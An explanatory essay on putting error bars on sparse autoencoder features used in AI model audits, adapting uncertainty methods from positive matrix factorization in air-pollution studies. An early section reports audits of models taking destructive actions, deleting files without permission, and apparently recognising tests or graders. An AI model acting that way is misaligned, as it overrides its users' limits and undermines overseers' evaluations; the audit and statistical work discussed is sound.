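# Putting error bars on the feature decompositions used in model audits

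## What a feature decomposition claims, and where its uncertainty comes from

A large language model turns text into long lists of numbers, transforms those lists layer by layer, and turns the result back into text. A feature decomposition rewrites the intermediate lists as sums of reusable parts from a limited set. A common method is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network trained to rebuild the intermediate lists from a few active features drawn from a large dictionary. Auditors use SAEs to look for evidence that a model's outputs do not give, such as signs that when a model broke a rule, it internally represented the act as forbidden.

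Such features usually come without any statement of how much they would change if someone fitted the decomposition again, and they can change a good deal. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) survey research on the internal mechanisms of neural networks. The problems they list with SAEs include features that differ between training runs and doubts about whether the data can determine the features at all.

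Air-pollution scientists have a similar problem and have worked on it for longer. They measure the chemicals in many air samples, split the measurements into a few sources such as traffic or wood smoke, and need to know how far to trust the split. Their standard method is positive matrix factorization (PMF). *Methods for estimating uncertainty in factor analytic solutions* (Paatero, Eberly and colleagues, 2014) describes three ways of putting intervals on PMF results, all of which the US Environmental Protection Agency includes in its PMF software. The algebra of PMF is similar enough to that of an SAE that auditors can try to borrow these procedures, though some will fail because of the differences.

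### An audit that rests on features

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (September 2025) was the first of the safety and capability reports it publishes with its Claude models to use tools of this kind. By February 2026, Anthropic was experimenting with SAE features as practical tools in its alignment assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. In the April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic used them to study why the model sometimes took overly aggressive actions. It examined prototypical examples of such actions, the internal representations "mediating destructive actions", and a group of "transgressive action" features that Anthropic says have a dual role.

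*White-Box Interpretability*, an online summary of the card's methods, reports that Anthropic trained an SAE on activations from a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model. The activations came from a snapshot taken during post-training, the stage in which a developer turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. To find the features that mattered causally, the researchers used gradient attributions, which estimate how much a small change in each feature would alter the model's output. The features carry labels such as "strategic manipulation", "security bypass" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing".

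Suppose an auditor working this way reports that the "security bypass" feature was driving a model when it deleted files it had no permission to touch. That one sentence contains four claims:

1. The feature exists. It belongs to the model's activations and is no accident of one training run.
2. It means what its label says.
3. It was active to a certain degree at that point in the transcript.
4. It changed what the model did.

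Evidence for one of these claims is often weak evidence for the next. For example, a convincing label is weak evidence that a feature exists. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work by Heap and colleagues, who trained SAEs on language models with random weights. Those models had learned nothing, yet automatic labelling still produced plausible descriptions of their features.

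It is just as easy to assume too quickly that an active feature affects what the model does. In its June 2026 card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic relied mainly on a different instrument, the natural language autoencoder (NLA), which translates an activation into a short English description. In one test, the researchers began the model's reply with harmful text. The model continued briefly, then stopped and declined. The NLA descriptions repeatedly framed the situation as a test, though the model's own text never mentioned one. Anthropic could not determine whether the suspicion contributed to the refusal. It warns generally that such descriptions can be hallucinated, and that on their own they indicate an association with a concept but don't establish that the model is reasoning about it or acting on it. The same caution applies to an SAE feature that activates on a transcript.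 Only an intervention can test the fourth claim, and the same card reports one. When the researchers steered the model's activations against awareness of graders, its communication in coding environments changed.

Uncertainty also arises when the model analysed is not the model released. For Claude Opus 5, in July 2026, Anthropic analysed activations from an earlier training snapshot rather than from the released model. Applying a finding about the snapshot to the released model requires the further assumption that the relevant features survived the rest of training.

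Developers know how to report uncertainty. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, the behavioural scores are averages over about 4,100 automated investigations per model and have 95% confidence intervals. About ten pages later, the card presents readouts of the model's internals as quoted phrases and a list of behavioural patterns, without confidence intervals.

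### Activations and the sparse autoencoder

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it computes a vector $\mathbf{h}$ of $d$ numbers for each token, called the token's activation. In the smallest version of GPT-2, $d$ is 768. Single entries of $\mathbf{h}$ rarely correspond to anything a person would recognise. The working assumption behind sparse autoencoders (SAEs) is that directions in this vector space do, and that only a few of them are in use on any given token.

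Gerasimov and colleagues write the SAE in its usual form. The encoder multiplies the activation by a matrix, adds a constant, and passes the result through a sparsifier $\sigma$, a function that sets most entries to zero and leaves none negative:

$$\mathbf{z} = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\mathbf{h} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}})$$

The result $\mathbf{z}$ is the code, the list of feature activations for that token. The decoder then rebuilds the activation from the code:

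$$\hat{\mathbf{h}} = W_{\text{dec}}\mathbf{z} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}} = \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}} + \sum_{k=1}^{K} z_k \mathbf{w}_k$$

Here $\mathbf{w}_k$ is column $k$ of the decoder matrix. It is the direction of feature $k$, and the $K$ columns together are the dictionary. Training adjusts both matrices and both constants to make the following loss small across a large collection of tokens:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert \mathbf{h} - \hat{\mathbf{h}} \rVert_2^2 + \alpha \, \mathcal{L}_{\text{reg}}(\mathbf{z})$$

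The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second, with weight $\alpha$, is an optional penalty on codes that use too many features.

SAE variants differ mostly in the sparsifier. The original kind zeroes negative values and relies on the penalty to keep the rest small. A TopK SAE keeps the $k$ largest values and zeroes the rest, so it needs no penalty to limit the number of active features. A JumpReLU SAE learns a separate threshold for each feature. In their main experiments, Gerasimov and colleagues use TopK SAEs with 16,384 features, of which 64 may be active at once, so about 99.6% of every code is zero.

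Doubling a feature's direction $\mathbf{w}_k$ and halving its activity $z_k$ leaves the reconstruction unchanged, so the reported size of $z_k$ is meaningful only if a convention fixes the length of $\mathbf{w}_k$. Gerasimov and colleagues scale every direction to length one after training.

### Positive matrix factorization

In source apportionment the data form a table. Row $i$ is an air sample, perhaps one day's filter from a monitoring station, and column $j$ is a chemical species such as sulfate or lead. PMF models each entry as

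$$x_{ij} = \sum_{k=1}^{p} g_{ik} f_{kj} + e_{ij}$$

Each of the $p$ factors has a profile, the numbers $f_{kj}$ that describe its chemical composition, and a contribution $g_{ik}$ to every sample. The residual $e_{ij}$ is the part of the data that the factors don't explain. Profiles cannot be negative, because no source emits a negative amount of a chemical. No factor may make a significantly negative contribution to any sample.

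The analyst also supplies an uncertainty $u_{ij}$ for every measurement. The fit minimizes

$$Q = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \sum_{j=1}^{m} \left( \frac{e_{ij}}{u_{ij}} \right)^2$$

A residual of 2 adds 4 to $Q$ if the measurement's uncertainty is 1, but only 0.25 if the uncertainty is 4. As Paatero and colleagues explain, this weighting lets analysts keep readings below an instrument's detection limit and give them less influence. It also gives $Q$ a natural scale, because each measurement adds roughly 1 if the model and the uncertainties are both right.

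### The two models side by side

| Role | PMF on air samples | SAE on activations |
|---|---|---|
| One observation | A sample | The activation at one token |
| What each observation lists | Amounts of chemical species | Values along activation dimensions |
| The reusable parts | Factor profiles $f_{kj}$ | Decoder directions $\mathbf{w}_k$ |
| How much of each part is present | Contributions $g_{ik}$ | The code $\mathbf{z}$ |
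| What is left over | Residual $e_{ij}$ | Reconstruction error $\mathbf{h} - \hat{\mathbf{h}}$ |
| What the fit minimizes | $Q$ | Squared error, plus a sparsity penalty in some variants |
| Number of parts | Usually fewer than ten | Often tens of thousands |
| Known error for each value | Yes, estimated by the analyst | None |
| Signs | Profiles non-negative, contributions nearly so | Codes non-negative, directions of either sign |
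| Source of the amounts | Fitted sample by sample | Computed by the encoder |

The difference in size limits which checks an auditor can practically run. A PMF solution with eight factors and 25 species has 200 profile values, and an analyst can shift each one in turn and refit the model. A dictionary of 16,384 features for the smallest GPT-2 has about 12.6 million decoder values, and each refit means training an SAE again. The dictionary also has about 21 features per activation dimension, so its features can combine to produce the same activation in far more ways than a chemist has to consider.

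A less obvious difference is that activations have no measurement error. A chemist who knows that an instrument measures lead to within, say, ten percent can judge a misfit against that error. A model computes its activations, and would compute them again identically apart from tiny rounding effects. All of an SAE's reconstruction error is therefore a failure of the SAE, and nothing outside the fit determines how much extra loss would be too much. Any procedure that accepts alternative solutions up to a set rise in $Q$ needs another way to choose that limit.

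Requiring values to be non-negative rules out rival solutions. PMF requires this of both factors, or nearly so, while an SAE requires it only of the codes, so two directions can cancel each other along any dimension. Sparsity partly compensates for the weaker constraint, because a code that must be almost entirely zero can be rearranged in fewer ways.

PMF has no counterpart to the SAE's encoder. PMF chooses each contribution to fit its own sample, whereas the encoder computes every code with one fixed formula. An auditor can apply that formula to new transcripts, but it can give a poor code even when the dictionary is good. Such an error would weaken the claim that a feature is active, but not the claim that it exists.

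### Causes of uncertainty

Paatero and colleagues name three causes of uncertainty in a PMF solution: random errors in the data, rotational ambiguity and modelling error. Each has a counterpart in SAEs. Because SAEs are large, the randomness of training is an important fourth cause.

In the chemical case, random error comes from measurement, since measuring the same filter twice gives two different values. For an SAE, the corresponding source is the choice of text. A different set of documents would have produced different activations and therefore a different fitted dictionary. Resampling methods address this source of error directly. The bootstrap, for example, refits the model on data sets drawn with replacement from the original.

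Rotational ambiguity means that different factors or features can fit the same data equally or almost equally well. In an invented example, source A emits 4 units of sulfate and 1 of lead, and source B emits 1 of sulfate and 3 of lead. Monday's air holds two parts of A and one of B, which gives 9 sulfate and 5 lead. Tuesday's holds one part of A and two of B, which gives 6 sulfate and 7 lead. We can replace B with a source C that emits 3 sulfate and 3.5 lead and still reproduce both days exactly, using 1.5 parts of A and one of C for Monday and two parts of C alone for Tuesday. $Q$ is the same for both accounts, but source A contributes 5 of Tuesday's 13 units in the first and none in the second.

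In matrix terms, replacing the contributions $G$ with $GT$ and the profiles $F$ with $T^{-1}F$, for any invertible matrix $T$, leaves their product unchanged. Requiring non-negative values limits the choice of $T$, and zeros in the true contributions or profiles limit it further. For example, if the data also included a Wednesday when only source B was emitting, the second account would need minus half a part of A to match it, which non-negativity rules out. For this reason, Paatero and colleagues advise sampling under varied conditions, such as different weather patterns, and warn that when there are few zeros, this cause of uncertainty can outweigh the others.

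The same reasoning applies to codes. Two concepts that nearly always occur on the same tokens will be hard to separate, because few tokens show one without the other. Gerasimov and colleagues find that features in real SAEs that fail to recur from one run to the next still lie, as a group, in a region of activation space that does recur, which fits this account. They interpret this as different choices of basis within a shared region. If so, an auditor could be right that the model represents something in that region but wrong to single out one direction and name it.

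Modelling error arises when the form of the model is wrong. Paatero and colleagues list source profiles that change over time, a wrong number of factors, wrongly estimated uncertainties, and sources too weak or sporadic to get their own factor. In one of their examples, heavy snow stops highway traffic, so the day's sample looks like an outlier. An analyst who gives it little weight during data cleaning largely discards one of the best samples for separating traffic from other sources.

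This kind of error can arise in SAEs in many ways. A concept may need several dimensions, but an SAE gives each feature only one direction. The dictionary may be too small to hold a rare concept, or the encoder too simple to detect it. The training text may also contain few transcripts of the behaviour under investigation, which would leave the SAE with too few features to describe that behaviour.

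Which of these causes matters most depends on the amount of data. Random error shrinks as the data set grows. Rotational uncertainty tends to shrink too, since more samples usually bring more true zeros. There is no reason to expect modelling error to shrink, so Paatero and colleagues expect its relative weight to be greatest in the largest data sets. Researchers commonly train SAEs on hundreds of millions of tokens or more. For any feature that is active reasonably often, an interval that reflects only the choice of text would probably be very narrow, but that would be little evidence that the feature is real.

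Training is random because nobody can solve for the best SAE directly. It starts from random values, fixed by a number called the seed, and improves them step by step. Two runs with the same data and settings but different seeds can end with substantially different dictionaries. PMF has a mild form of this problem, so its users repeat the fit from several random starts and discard solutions whose $Q$ is too high. Repeating the fit takes little compute with a handful of factors but a lot with a large SAE.

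Rotational ambiguity and training randomness are overlapping but distinct sources of uncertainty. The data and the form of the model determine which solutions are equally good, while the random seed determines which of them a training run reaches, or whether it stops at a worse one. Disagreement between seeds can therefore come from ambiguity or from poor optimization, and the dictionaries alone may not show which. Agreement between seeds doesn't rule out ambiguity, because training can reach the same solution every time even when others fit just as well. An audit that relies on a single feature therefore needs both retraining with different seeds and a deliberate search for rival solutions.

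### Coverage and calibration

Paatero and colleagues want an interval around each profile value that contains the true value with high probability. Coverage is the share of intervals that do contain the true value, and intervals are calibrated when their coverage equals the stated level. For example, about 95 of 100 intervals stated at 95% should contain the true value. If only 60 do, the intervals are too narrow.

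Counting hits requires knowing the true values. In a simulation, the researcher sets them by picking the profiles and contributions, then adds noise of known size, runs the fit on the resulting table, and compares the output with the values that went in. The same method works for an SAE with artificial activations built from a planted dictionary.

Nobody has a list of the true features of a real language model, and this affects the four audit claims to different degrees. Existence can be restated as a reappearance rate, the share of independently trained SAEs that contain a match for the feature. This rate has a definite value for a given training recipe, and more training runs will estimate it better. An effect on behaviour also has a definite value once the auditor has specified the intervention and the set of prompts. A label's accuracy has a definite value only relative to an agreed test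 of what counts as an instance of the concept. Activity is harder to define because it has no definite value until someone has settled which direction the feature is, and that direction is uncertain.

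## How source apportionment chooses factors and puts intervals on them

An analyst starting a PMF study has a table of measurements, an uncertainty for each one, and usually no firm idea of how many sources there are. *EPA Positive Matrix Factorization (PMF) 5.0 Fundamentals and User Guide* (Norris, Duvall and colleagues, 2014) describes the usual procedure. The analyst checks the data, picks a number of factors, fits the model from many random starting points and keeps the fit with the lowest $Q$. The analyst then runs three error analyses: resampling the data, displacing fitted values, and a combination of the two. If these reveal problems, the analyst tries fewer factors, drops a marginal species or removes an unusual event, and fits again.

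### Q, expected Q and the number of factors

Even with the right model and the right uncertainties, $Q$ comes out below the number of measurements, because the fit bends towards the noise and every fitted value soaks up roughly one unit of misfit. Expected $Q$ is therefore the number of data values minus the number of fitted elements. For $n$ samples, $m$ species and $p$ factors,

$$Q_{\text{exp}} = nm - p(n+m)$$

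Brown, Eberly and colleagues (2015), in *Methods for estimating uncertainty in PMF solutions*, compute it for fine-particle samples from a monitoring site in Sacramento, California. They have 642 samples and 19 species, so with five factors

$$Q_{\text{exp}} = 642 \times 19 - 5 \times (642 + 19) = 12{,}198 - 3{,}305 = 8{,}893$$

Each additional factor adds 642 contributions and 19 profile values, so it lowers expected $Q$ by 661. The count excludes weak species, whose measurements are so noisy that the analyst has the software triple their uncertainties. These species hardly affect the fit.

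If the ratio of $Q$ to expected $Q$ is 1, the misfit is as large as the analyst predicted. If it is 4, a typical residual is twice its stated uncertainty, and something is wrong. There may be too few factors, the uncertainties may be too small, or the sources may change their composition over time, and the analyst can't tell which from the ratio alone. Analysts normally use a robust version of $Q$, which reduces the weight of any value whose residual exceeds four times its uncertainty, so that a few outliers don't dominate the total.

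Adding a factor gives the model more freedom, so $Q$ falls whether or not the new factor is real. Analysts therefore watch how fast the ratio of $Q$ to its expected value falls. Brown and colleagues treat a very small drop as a sign that there may be too many factors. The rest of the evidence about the number of factors comes from the error analyses, and sometimes no number is satisfactory. Brown and colleagues describe a hypothetical data set in which four factors have a unique solution but fit badly, while five fit well but two of them keep swapping with each other. They recommend publishing both results.

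### Rotating two factors

The invented sources A and B from the previous section show how widely equally good answers can vary. Their profiles, in units of sulfate and lead, are $\mathbf{f}_1 = (4, 1)$ and $\mathbf{f}_2 = (1, 3)$. Suppose the two sources contribute (1, 2), (2, 1) and (3, 3) to three samples, and there is no measurement error. The measurements are then (6, 7), (9, 5) and (15, 12).

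Now subtract $t$ copies of B's profile from A's, and make up for it by raising B's contribution to each sample by $t$ times A's:

$$\mathbf{f}_1' = \mathbf{f}_1 - t\,\mathbf{f}_2, \qquad \mathbf{g}_2' = \mathbf{g}_2 + t\,\mathbf{g}_1$$

The two changes cancel, so the fit is perfect for any $t$, and only the ban on negative values limits $t$. A's new profile is $(4 - t,\ 1 - 3t)$, and its lead reaches zero at $t = 1/3$. B's new contributions are $2 + t$, $1 + 2t$ and $3 + 3t$, and the one for the second sample reaches zero at $t = -1/2$. With B's profile fixed, the amount of lead in A's profile can therefore be anything from 0 to 2.5. The true value is 1, but every value in that range fits the data equally well.

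At $t = -1/2$, A's profile is (4.5, 2.5), half of the second sample. A lower $t$ is impossible because that sample, the richest in A, would then need a negative amount of B. A purer sample would raise this lower limit. Suppose a fourth sample, taken on a day when B emitted nothing, has contributions (1, 0). B's new contribution to it is $t$, so $t$ can no longer be negative, and the lead in A's profile now lies between 0 and 1, a range 60 percent narrower than before.

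A zero in the profile limits $t$ in the other direction. If A emitted no lead, $t$ could not be positive either, so this rotation would be impossible. In practice, zeros limit rotations slightly less strictly, because the EPA software allows contributions as low as −0.2 on a scale where each factor's average is 1.

### Resampling and matching

The bootstrap is the oldest of the three error analyses in the software. The program draws blocks of consecutive samples, because neighbouring days tend to resemble each other and drawing samples one at a time would treat them as independent. Norris and colleagues recommend 100 resamples, or 50 for a quick look.

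The factors of each new fit come out in no fixed order, so the program has to match them with those of the original fit. (PMF users call this mapping.) It compares how the contributions vary across samples, using the uncentered correlation of the two series $\mathbf{u}$ and $\mathbf{v}$:

$$r = \frac{\mathbf{u} \cdot \mathbf{v}}{\sqrt{(\mathbf{u} \cdot \mathbf{u})(\mathbf{v} \cdot \mathbf{v})}}$$

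Machine-learning researchers call the uncentered correlation cosine similarity. Unlike the ordinary correlation coefficient, it is calculated without subtracting the means. Suppose a source emits almost steadily, with contributions of 10, 10 and 11 in one fit and 11, 10 and 10 in another. The ordinary correlation is −0.5, which would suggest two unrelated factors, while the uncentered correlation is 0.997. The drawback is that two different steady sources would also score close to 1.

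The method matches each resampled factor to the original factor it correlates with most, but leaves it unmatched if the correlation doesn't exceed a threshold. Paatero and colleagues and Brown and colleagues both set the threshold at 0.8. Norris and colleagues give a default of 0.6 and describe it as an ordinary correlation, so matching rates from different studies may not be comparable. Two resampled factors can also match the same original factor. After matching, the interval for each profile value runs from its 5th to its 95th percentile across the resamples.

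Norris and colleagues use the matching rate as a diagnostic, advising a closer look at any factor that matches in about 80 percent of resamples or fewer. Simulations by Paatero and colleagues suggest some caution about that threshold. In one, a real sea-salt source consisted almost entirely of chlorine and showed up strongly on only a few days. With 50 samples and realistic noise, its factor matched in only 67 percent of resamples. In another, the researchers deliberately fitted five factors to data from four sources. With 50 samples, the surplus factor matched in only 20 percent of resamples. With 261 samples, the fit split the coal source in two, and both halves matched in 80 percent of resamples. A real source can therefore match less often than half of a wrongly split one, at least when the data sets differ.

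How the bootstrap handles rotation depends on a few important samples. In the four-sample example, a resample misses the clean day with probability $(3/4)^4$, or about 32 percent, and the lead in A's profile can then reach 2.5 again. In a large data set, any given sample is missing from about 37 percent of resamples. As Paatero and colleagues explain, the wider interval is right only if the zero is untrustworthy, either because the clean day was a measurement mistake or because it would not happen again. Even when a resample permits a range of solutions, each refit lands on only one of them, and nothing makes the refits spread out over the range.

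### Displacing fitted values

Paatero and colleagues developed displacement analysis to search that range on purpose. The program takes one profile value $f_{kj}$, holds it at a new value $d$, and refits everything else. It then records how much worse the fit has become:

$$dQ(d) = Q(f_{kj} = d) - Q_{\text{opt}}$$

Here $Q_{\text{opt}}$ is the $Q$ of the undisturbed fit. The program pushes the value up until $dQ$ reaches a limit, $dQ^{\max}$, and then does the same downwards. The two stopping points are the ends of the interval. If the value reaches zero first, the interval ends there.

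In the three-sample example, the program could adjust B's profile too. With A's average contribution held constant to fix the scale, the lead in A's profile could fall from 1 to 0 or rise to about 2.78 while $dQ$ stayed at zero, so a tighter limit on $dQ$ would not shorten the interval. Where there is no rotational ambiguity, the width grows with the square root of the limit, so quadrupling $dQ^{\max}$ doubles it. The program therefore uses several limits, typically 4, 8, 16 and 32, and the analyst can compare the widths to tell rotational ambiguity from noise.

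The smallest limit comes from an analogy with ordinary least squares, where a rise of 4 in a weighted sum of squares corresponds to two standard errors. Paatero and colleagues regard the resulting intervals as a minimum, provided the stated uncertainties are reasonable. They don't think theory can supply a better limit for real data. Modelling errors probably make $Q$ vary in proportion to the size of the data set, and the variation that matters might be 1 percent of $Q$ for one kind of data and 5 percent or 0.5 percent for another. Analysts have to learn how much variation matters from experience with data of the same kind.

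Displacement also assumes the stated uncertainties are correct. If they are too small, or if the errors in different measurements are correlated, the intervals are too narrow. The program doesn't displace weak species, because the analyst has inflated their uncertainties on purpose and the intervals would be far too wide.

Each interval gives the range of one value on its own, so the ends of different intervals may not occur together in any solution. In the example, A's sulfate can go as low as about 1.57 and its lead as high as about 2.78, but not at the same time, because the lowest sulfate occurs where the lead is zero. Paatero and colleagues compare their method with one that Gemperline proposed for analytical chemistry in 1999, which searches for the extreme versions of a whole factor. Those extremes are actual solutions, while a profile assembled from the upper ends of separate displacement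 intervals may not be.

If a displacement makes $Q$ fall, the original fit was not the best available, and the analyst has to search again from more random starts. Norris and colleagues suggest 40 starts if $Q$ drops by more than 0.5 percent, and advise against publishing displacement results if it drops by more than 1 percent.

### Factor swaps

Displacement can also change a factor so much that it turns into another one. Paatero and colleagues call this a factor swap and write that its importance surprised them. To detect swaps, the program correlates each factor's contributions before the displacement with every factor's contributions after it. Normally each factor correlates best with itself. After a swap, the new factor 2 might correlate weakly with the old factor 2 and almost perfectly with the old factor 5.

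If factor 2 can gradually turn into factor 5 without spoiling the fit, every mixture along the way fits too, and the analyst has no reason to choose one of them as the solution. The completed swap is harmless, since it is the same physical model with two labels exchanged. Norris and colleagues say that nobody should interpret a solution with swaps at the smallest limit. But swaps often involve only some of the factors, and Paatero and colleagues think the others may still be informative.

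### The combined method

The third analysis runs a displacement on every bootstrap resample. Paatero and colleagues picture the acceptable solutions as a region. Displacement measures the region around one solution and resampling shifts the region, so together they cover both rotation and random error. Because resampling already accounts for much of the noise, the displacements can be smaller, with limits of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4. This makes the combined method less sensitive to misstated uncertainties. The interval runs from the 5th percentile of the minima to the 95th percentile of the maxima.

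To save time, analysts displace only a few "active" values, usually the species that identify each source, such as silicon for soil. The program calculates intervals for the other values from how far they move while it displaces the active ones, and those intervals tend to be too short. The program also discards resamples in which factors swap or $Q$ drops sharply. According to Paatero and colleagues, there is no way yet to say how many discards are too many. This matters because the solution was least stable in the discarded resamples.

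Brown and colleagues use the interval ratio, the length of an interval divided by its midpoint, to compare species whose concentrations differ by orders of magnitude. An interval from 9 to 11 has a ratio of 0.2. Every interval that starts at zero has the maximum ratio of 2, whatever its length. The lead in A's profile has a ratio of 2 with or without the clean day, although that day makes its range much shorter. A ratio of 2 is still a clear warning when it occurs for the species used to name a factor, because the factor might contain none of that species. In such cases, Paatero and colleagues recommend that analysts refer to the uncertainty of "factor F1" rather than of "the diesel factor".

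### Why Fpeak gives only a lower bound

Before these methods existed, many analysts studied rotation with a setting called Fpeak. Positive values push the fit towards sharper profiles and more blurred contributions, and negative values do the opposite. The analyst tries a few values, checks that $Q$ has not risen too much, and sees how far the profiles have moved.

Varying a single setting traces only one path through the possible solutions. Once the scale of each factor is fixed, there are $p(p-1)$ independent ways to mix $p$ factors, or 2 for two factors and 42 for seven. In the small example, varying $t$ changes only A's profile and raises its lead to at most 2.5. Displacement would find an upper limit of 2.78, but reaching it requires B's profile to change as well, to (0, 1), while A's becomes (5, 2.78). Those two profiles also reproduce all three samples exactly, with no negative contributions.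 The spread Fpeak reveals is real, but Paatero and colleagues point out that an error analysis needs an upper limit on rotation, which Fpeak can't provide.

### What the analyses cost

Paatero and colleagues estimate the computing load for a large data set with 30 species and 10 factors, and therefore 300 profile values. They measure the load in PMF fits, each from a random start.

| Analysis | What the program runs | Approximate load |
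|---|---|---|
| Initial fit | 20 random starts | 20 |
| Bootstrap | 50 resamples | 50 |
| Displacement | 300 values, at about 10 units each | 3,000 |
| Combined method, one active value per factor | 50 resamples × 10 values, at about 10 units each | 5,000 |
| Combined method, every value active | 50 resamples × 300 values, at about 10 units each | 150,000 |

These figures are rough. The computational load per displaced value may be only a few units when the solution is well defined and several tens when it is not, so the analysis takes longest on the solutions that most need it. The run times are modest. On an ordinary desktop computer, Brown and colleagues needed 1 hour for displacement and 3 hours for the combined method on the Sacramento data. On a larger dataset from Las Vegas, they needed 9 hours for displacement and 16 for the combined method.

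An auditor might be able to train a small sparse autoencoder fifty times, which would match the number of bootstrap runs here. The auditor would have to limit displacement to a few active values, as PMF users do in the combined method.

### Sacramento with five, six and seven factors

The Sacramento samples date from July 2003 to February 2009. Brown and colleagues left out nine days with fireworks and fitted the rest with five, six and seven factors. They used 400 bootstrap resamples in blocks of three days, and 50 resamples for the combined method.

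The five-factor solution had factors for nitrate, sulfate, soil, wood burning, and chlorine with sodium. Adding a sixth factor moved copper, chromium and nickel out of the burning and soil factors into a new metals factor. Adding a seventh separated sodium from chlorine.

| | 5 factors | 6 factors | 7 factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected $Q$ | 8,893 | 8,232 | 7,571 |
| Robust $Q$ | 48,929 | 40,604 | 35,572 |
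| Ratio | 5.5 | 4.93 | 4.63 |
| Factors matched in under 100% of resamples | Chlorine 86% | Copper 94% | Sodium 72%, copper 80% |
| Displacement swaps | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Combined-method runs with swaps | 0% | 0% | 28% |

The ratio drops by about 0.6 from five factors to six and by 0.3 from six to seven, which is weak evidence for six factors. (The $Q$ values for seven factors actually give a ratio of 4.70, which makes the second drop even smaller.) An analyst who cared only about the fit might well have preferred seven, because the model then also predicted aluminium, calcium and sodium well.

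The error analyses give stronger evidence against the seventh factor. The sodium factor was matched in only 72 percent of resamples, and adding it lowered the copper factor's match rate from 94 to 80 percent. Factors swapped in 28 percent of the combined runs. The bootstrap interval for copper in the copper factor ran from 0.00012 to 0.0065 micrograms, a more than fiftyfold range with an interval ratio of 1.93. Brown and colleagues conclude that the seven-factor solution is unstable and that analysts should probably not use it.

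Six factors is a reasonable choice, but not every factor is well determined. In the combined method, the interval ratio for copper was already close to 2 with six factors, as it was for chlorine with five. Comparing interval widths at different values of $dQ^{\max}$ also shows some ambiguity. With five factors, the intervals for sulfate, chlorine and silicon doubled when $dQ^{\max}$ quadrupled, as expected from noise. The intervals for nitrate hardly changed, which is a sign of rotation. With six factors, only chlorine still followed the noise pattern.

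The high ratio is another reason to treat the displacement intervals with care. A limit of 4 is about a hundredth of one percent of the six-factor $Q$. If the ratio of 4.93 arose entirely because the stated uncertainties were too small, they would need to be about 2.2 times larger. A limit of 4 on the corrected scale would then be about 20 on the original one, and the intervals that depend on noise would be about 2.2 times wider. Brown and colleagues consider displacement invalid once $Q$ is ten or more times its expected value, so Sacramento is within their rule, but not by a wide margin.

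Displacement produced no swaps here, even with seven factors, or in the other two real data sets that Brown and colleagues analysed. In the simulations by Paatero and colleagues, using one factor too many did cause swaps. Swaps are therefore good evidence of a problem, but their absence from real data is weak evidence that the number of factors is right.

The Las Vegas data, on organic particles beside a motorway, show why analysts run all three methods. The four-factor solution matched in every bootstrap resample and had no displacement swaps, but factors swapped in 46 percent of the combined runs. Brown and colleagues kept the solution because they could interpret its factors clearly, though they treated one factor as less certain than the others. That may have been the right decision, but it depended on a chemist's knowledge of what the sources ought to look like.

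### What newer methods change

Dinh, Uzu and colleagues (2025), in *Toolbox for accurate estimation and validation of Positive Matrix Factorization solutions*, ran 13 tests on particle samples from three French sites to see which analyst choices matter. One result weakens the case for using the $Q$ ratio as a guide. Starting from an 11-factor solution for Grenoble, they added a tracer, a chemical that marks one source, and varied the precision of its measurements. PMF sometimes gave the tracer its own factor and sometimes scattered it over as many as seven others, but the $Q$ ratio stayed between 2.1 and 2.3 throughout.

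Precision mattered most. Dinh and colleagues recommend tracers with a signal-to-noise value of at least 3, meaning concentrations around four times their uncertainty, and an $R^2$ below 0.3 with every other species. They reached 14 factors with two made-up tracers that roughly met these conditions, whereas published studies rarely exceed 10 to 12. This shows that PMF can separate that many factors, but it is weaker evidence about real sources, because an invented tracer that varies independently of everything else is about the easiest thing to separate.

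They also found that redundant inputs can make factors harder to separate. Wood smoke contains two closely related sugars, levoglucosan and mannosan, and many analysts include both. When Dinh and colleagues kept only levoglucosan, less of it leaked into the traffic factor, where it doesn't belong chemically. They attribute the leak to the rotational ambiguity that strongly correlated tracers can introduce. Finally, their software compares each fitted profile with a library of known source profiles, which has no counterpart for auditors of language models. It uses one distance that mostly reflects the major components and another that also takes account of minor ones.

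A different line of work tries to remove the ambiguity itself. Jin, Spada and colleagues (2025), in *Geometric Identification and Consistent Estimation of Source Apportionment*, estimate the share of each pollutant that comes from each source:

$$\phi_{kj} = \frac{\mu_k f_{kj}}{\sum_{l} \mu_l f_{lj}}$$

where $\mu_k$ is the average contribution of source $k$. The arbitrary scale of each factor cancels out of this share, but rotation still affects it. In the three-sample example, A's share of the lead is really 25 percent, but the equally good fits along the $t$ path put it anywhere from 0 to 62.5 percent.

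Jin and colleagues settle the rotation by treating each sample as a point whose coordinates are the proportions of the pollutants in it. Every sample is a mixture, so the points all lie inside a shape whose corners are the pure sources. Their algorithm, GeomNMF, picks the set of samples that spans the largest volume and treats those as the corners. They prove that the estimated shares converge to the true ones as the number of samples grows, provided each source occasionally comes close to being the only one present. The other sources don't have to be completely absent, which helps with air samples because some background from other sources is nearly always present.

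With few samples, however, the method picks one of the equally good solutions without proof that it is the right one. In the three-sample example, it would take the first two samples as the pure sources and give A 42 percent of the lead. It needs a nearly pure day for each source, and such days can be scarce. Jin and colleagues applied it to 2,025 days of aerosol measurements from the summit of the Greenland ice sheet and found six sources. Each source supplied more than 80 percent of the total on only 0.1 to 0.8 percent of days. The lowest share, for a source they identify as shipping, amounts to about two days in the record.

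They chose six sources partly by rank stability, which measures how often each element keeps the same top source across bootstrap resamples. A measure based on the relative spread of the estimated shares favoured five. They gave priority to rank stability because policy decisions usually depend on the leading source, and because six sources separated pollution from natural dust more clearly. GeomNMF scored 0.89 on rank stability, against 0.71 for a Python version of PMF, which also fitted the data much less closely. The comparison of fit is a little unfair to PMF, because PMF weights each residual by its uncertainty and the measure of fit did not.

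The geometric approach has its greatest advantage on large datasets. *Source apportionment of air pollution burden using geometric non-negative matrix factorization* (Jin, Salmerón and colleagues, 2025) applies it to 451,946 one-minute records of eight pollutants from sensors near a coal terminal in Baltimore. That is about 3.6 million values, while the EPA software accepts fewer than 500,000. Each bootstrap run took about ten minutes on a laptop.

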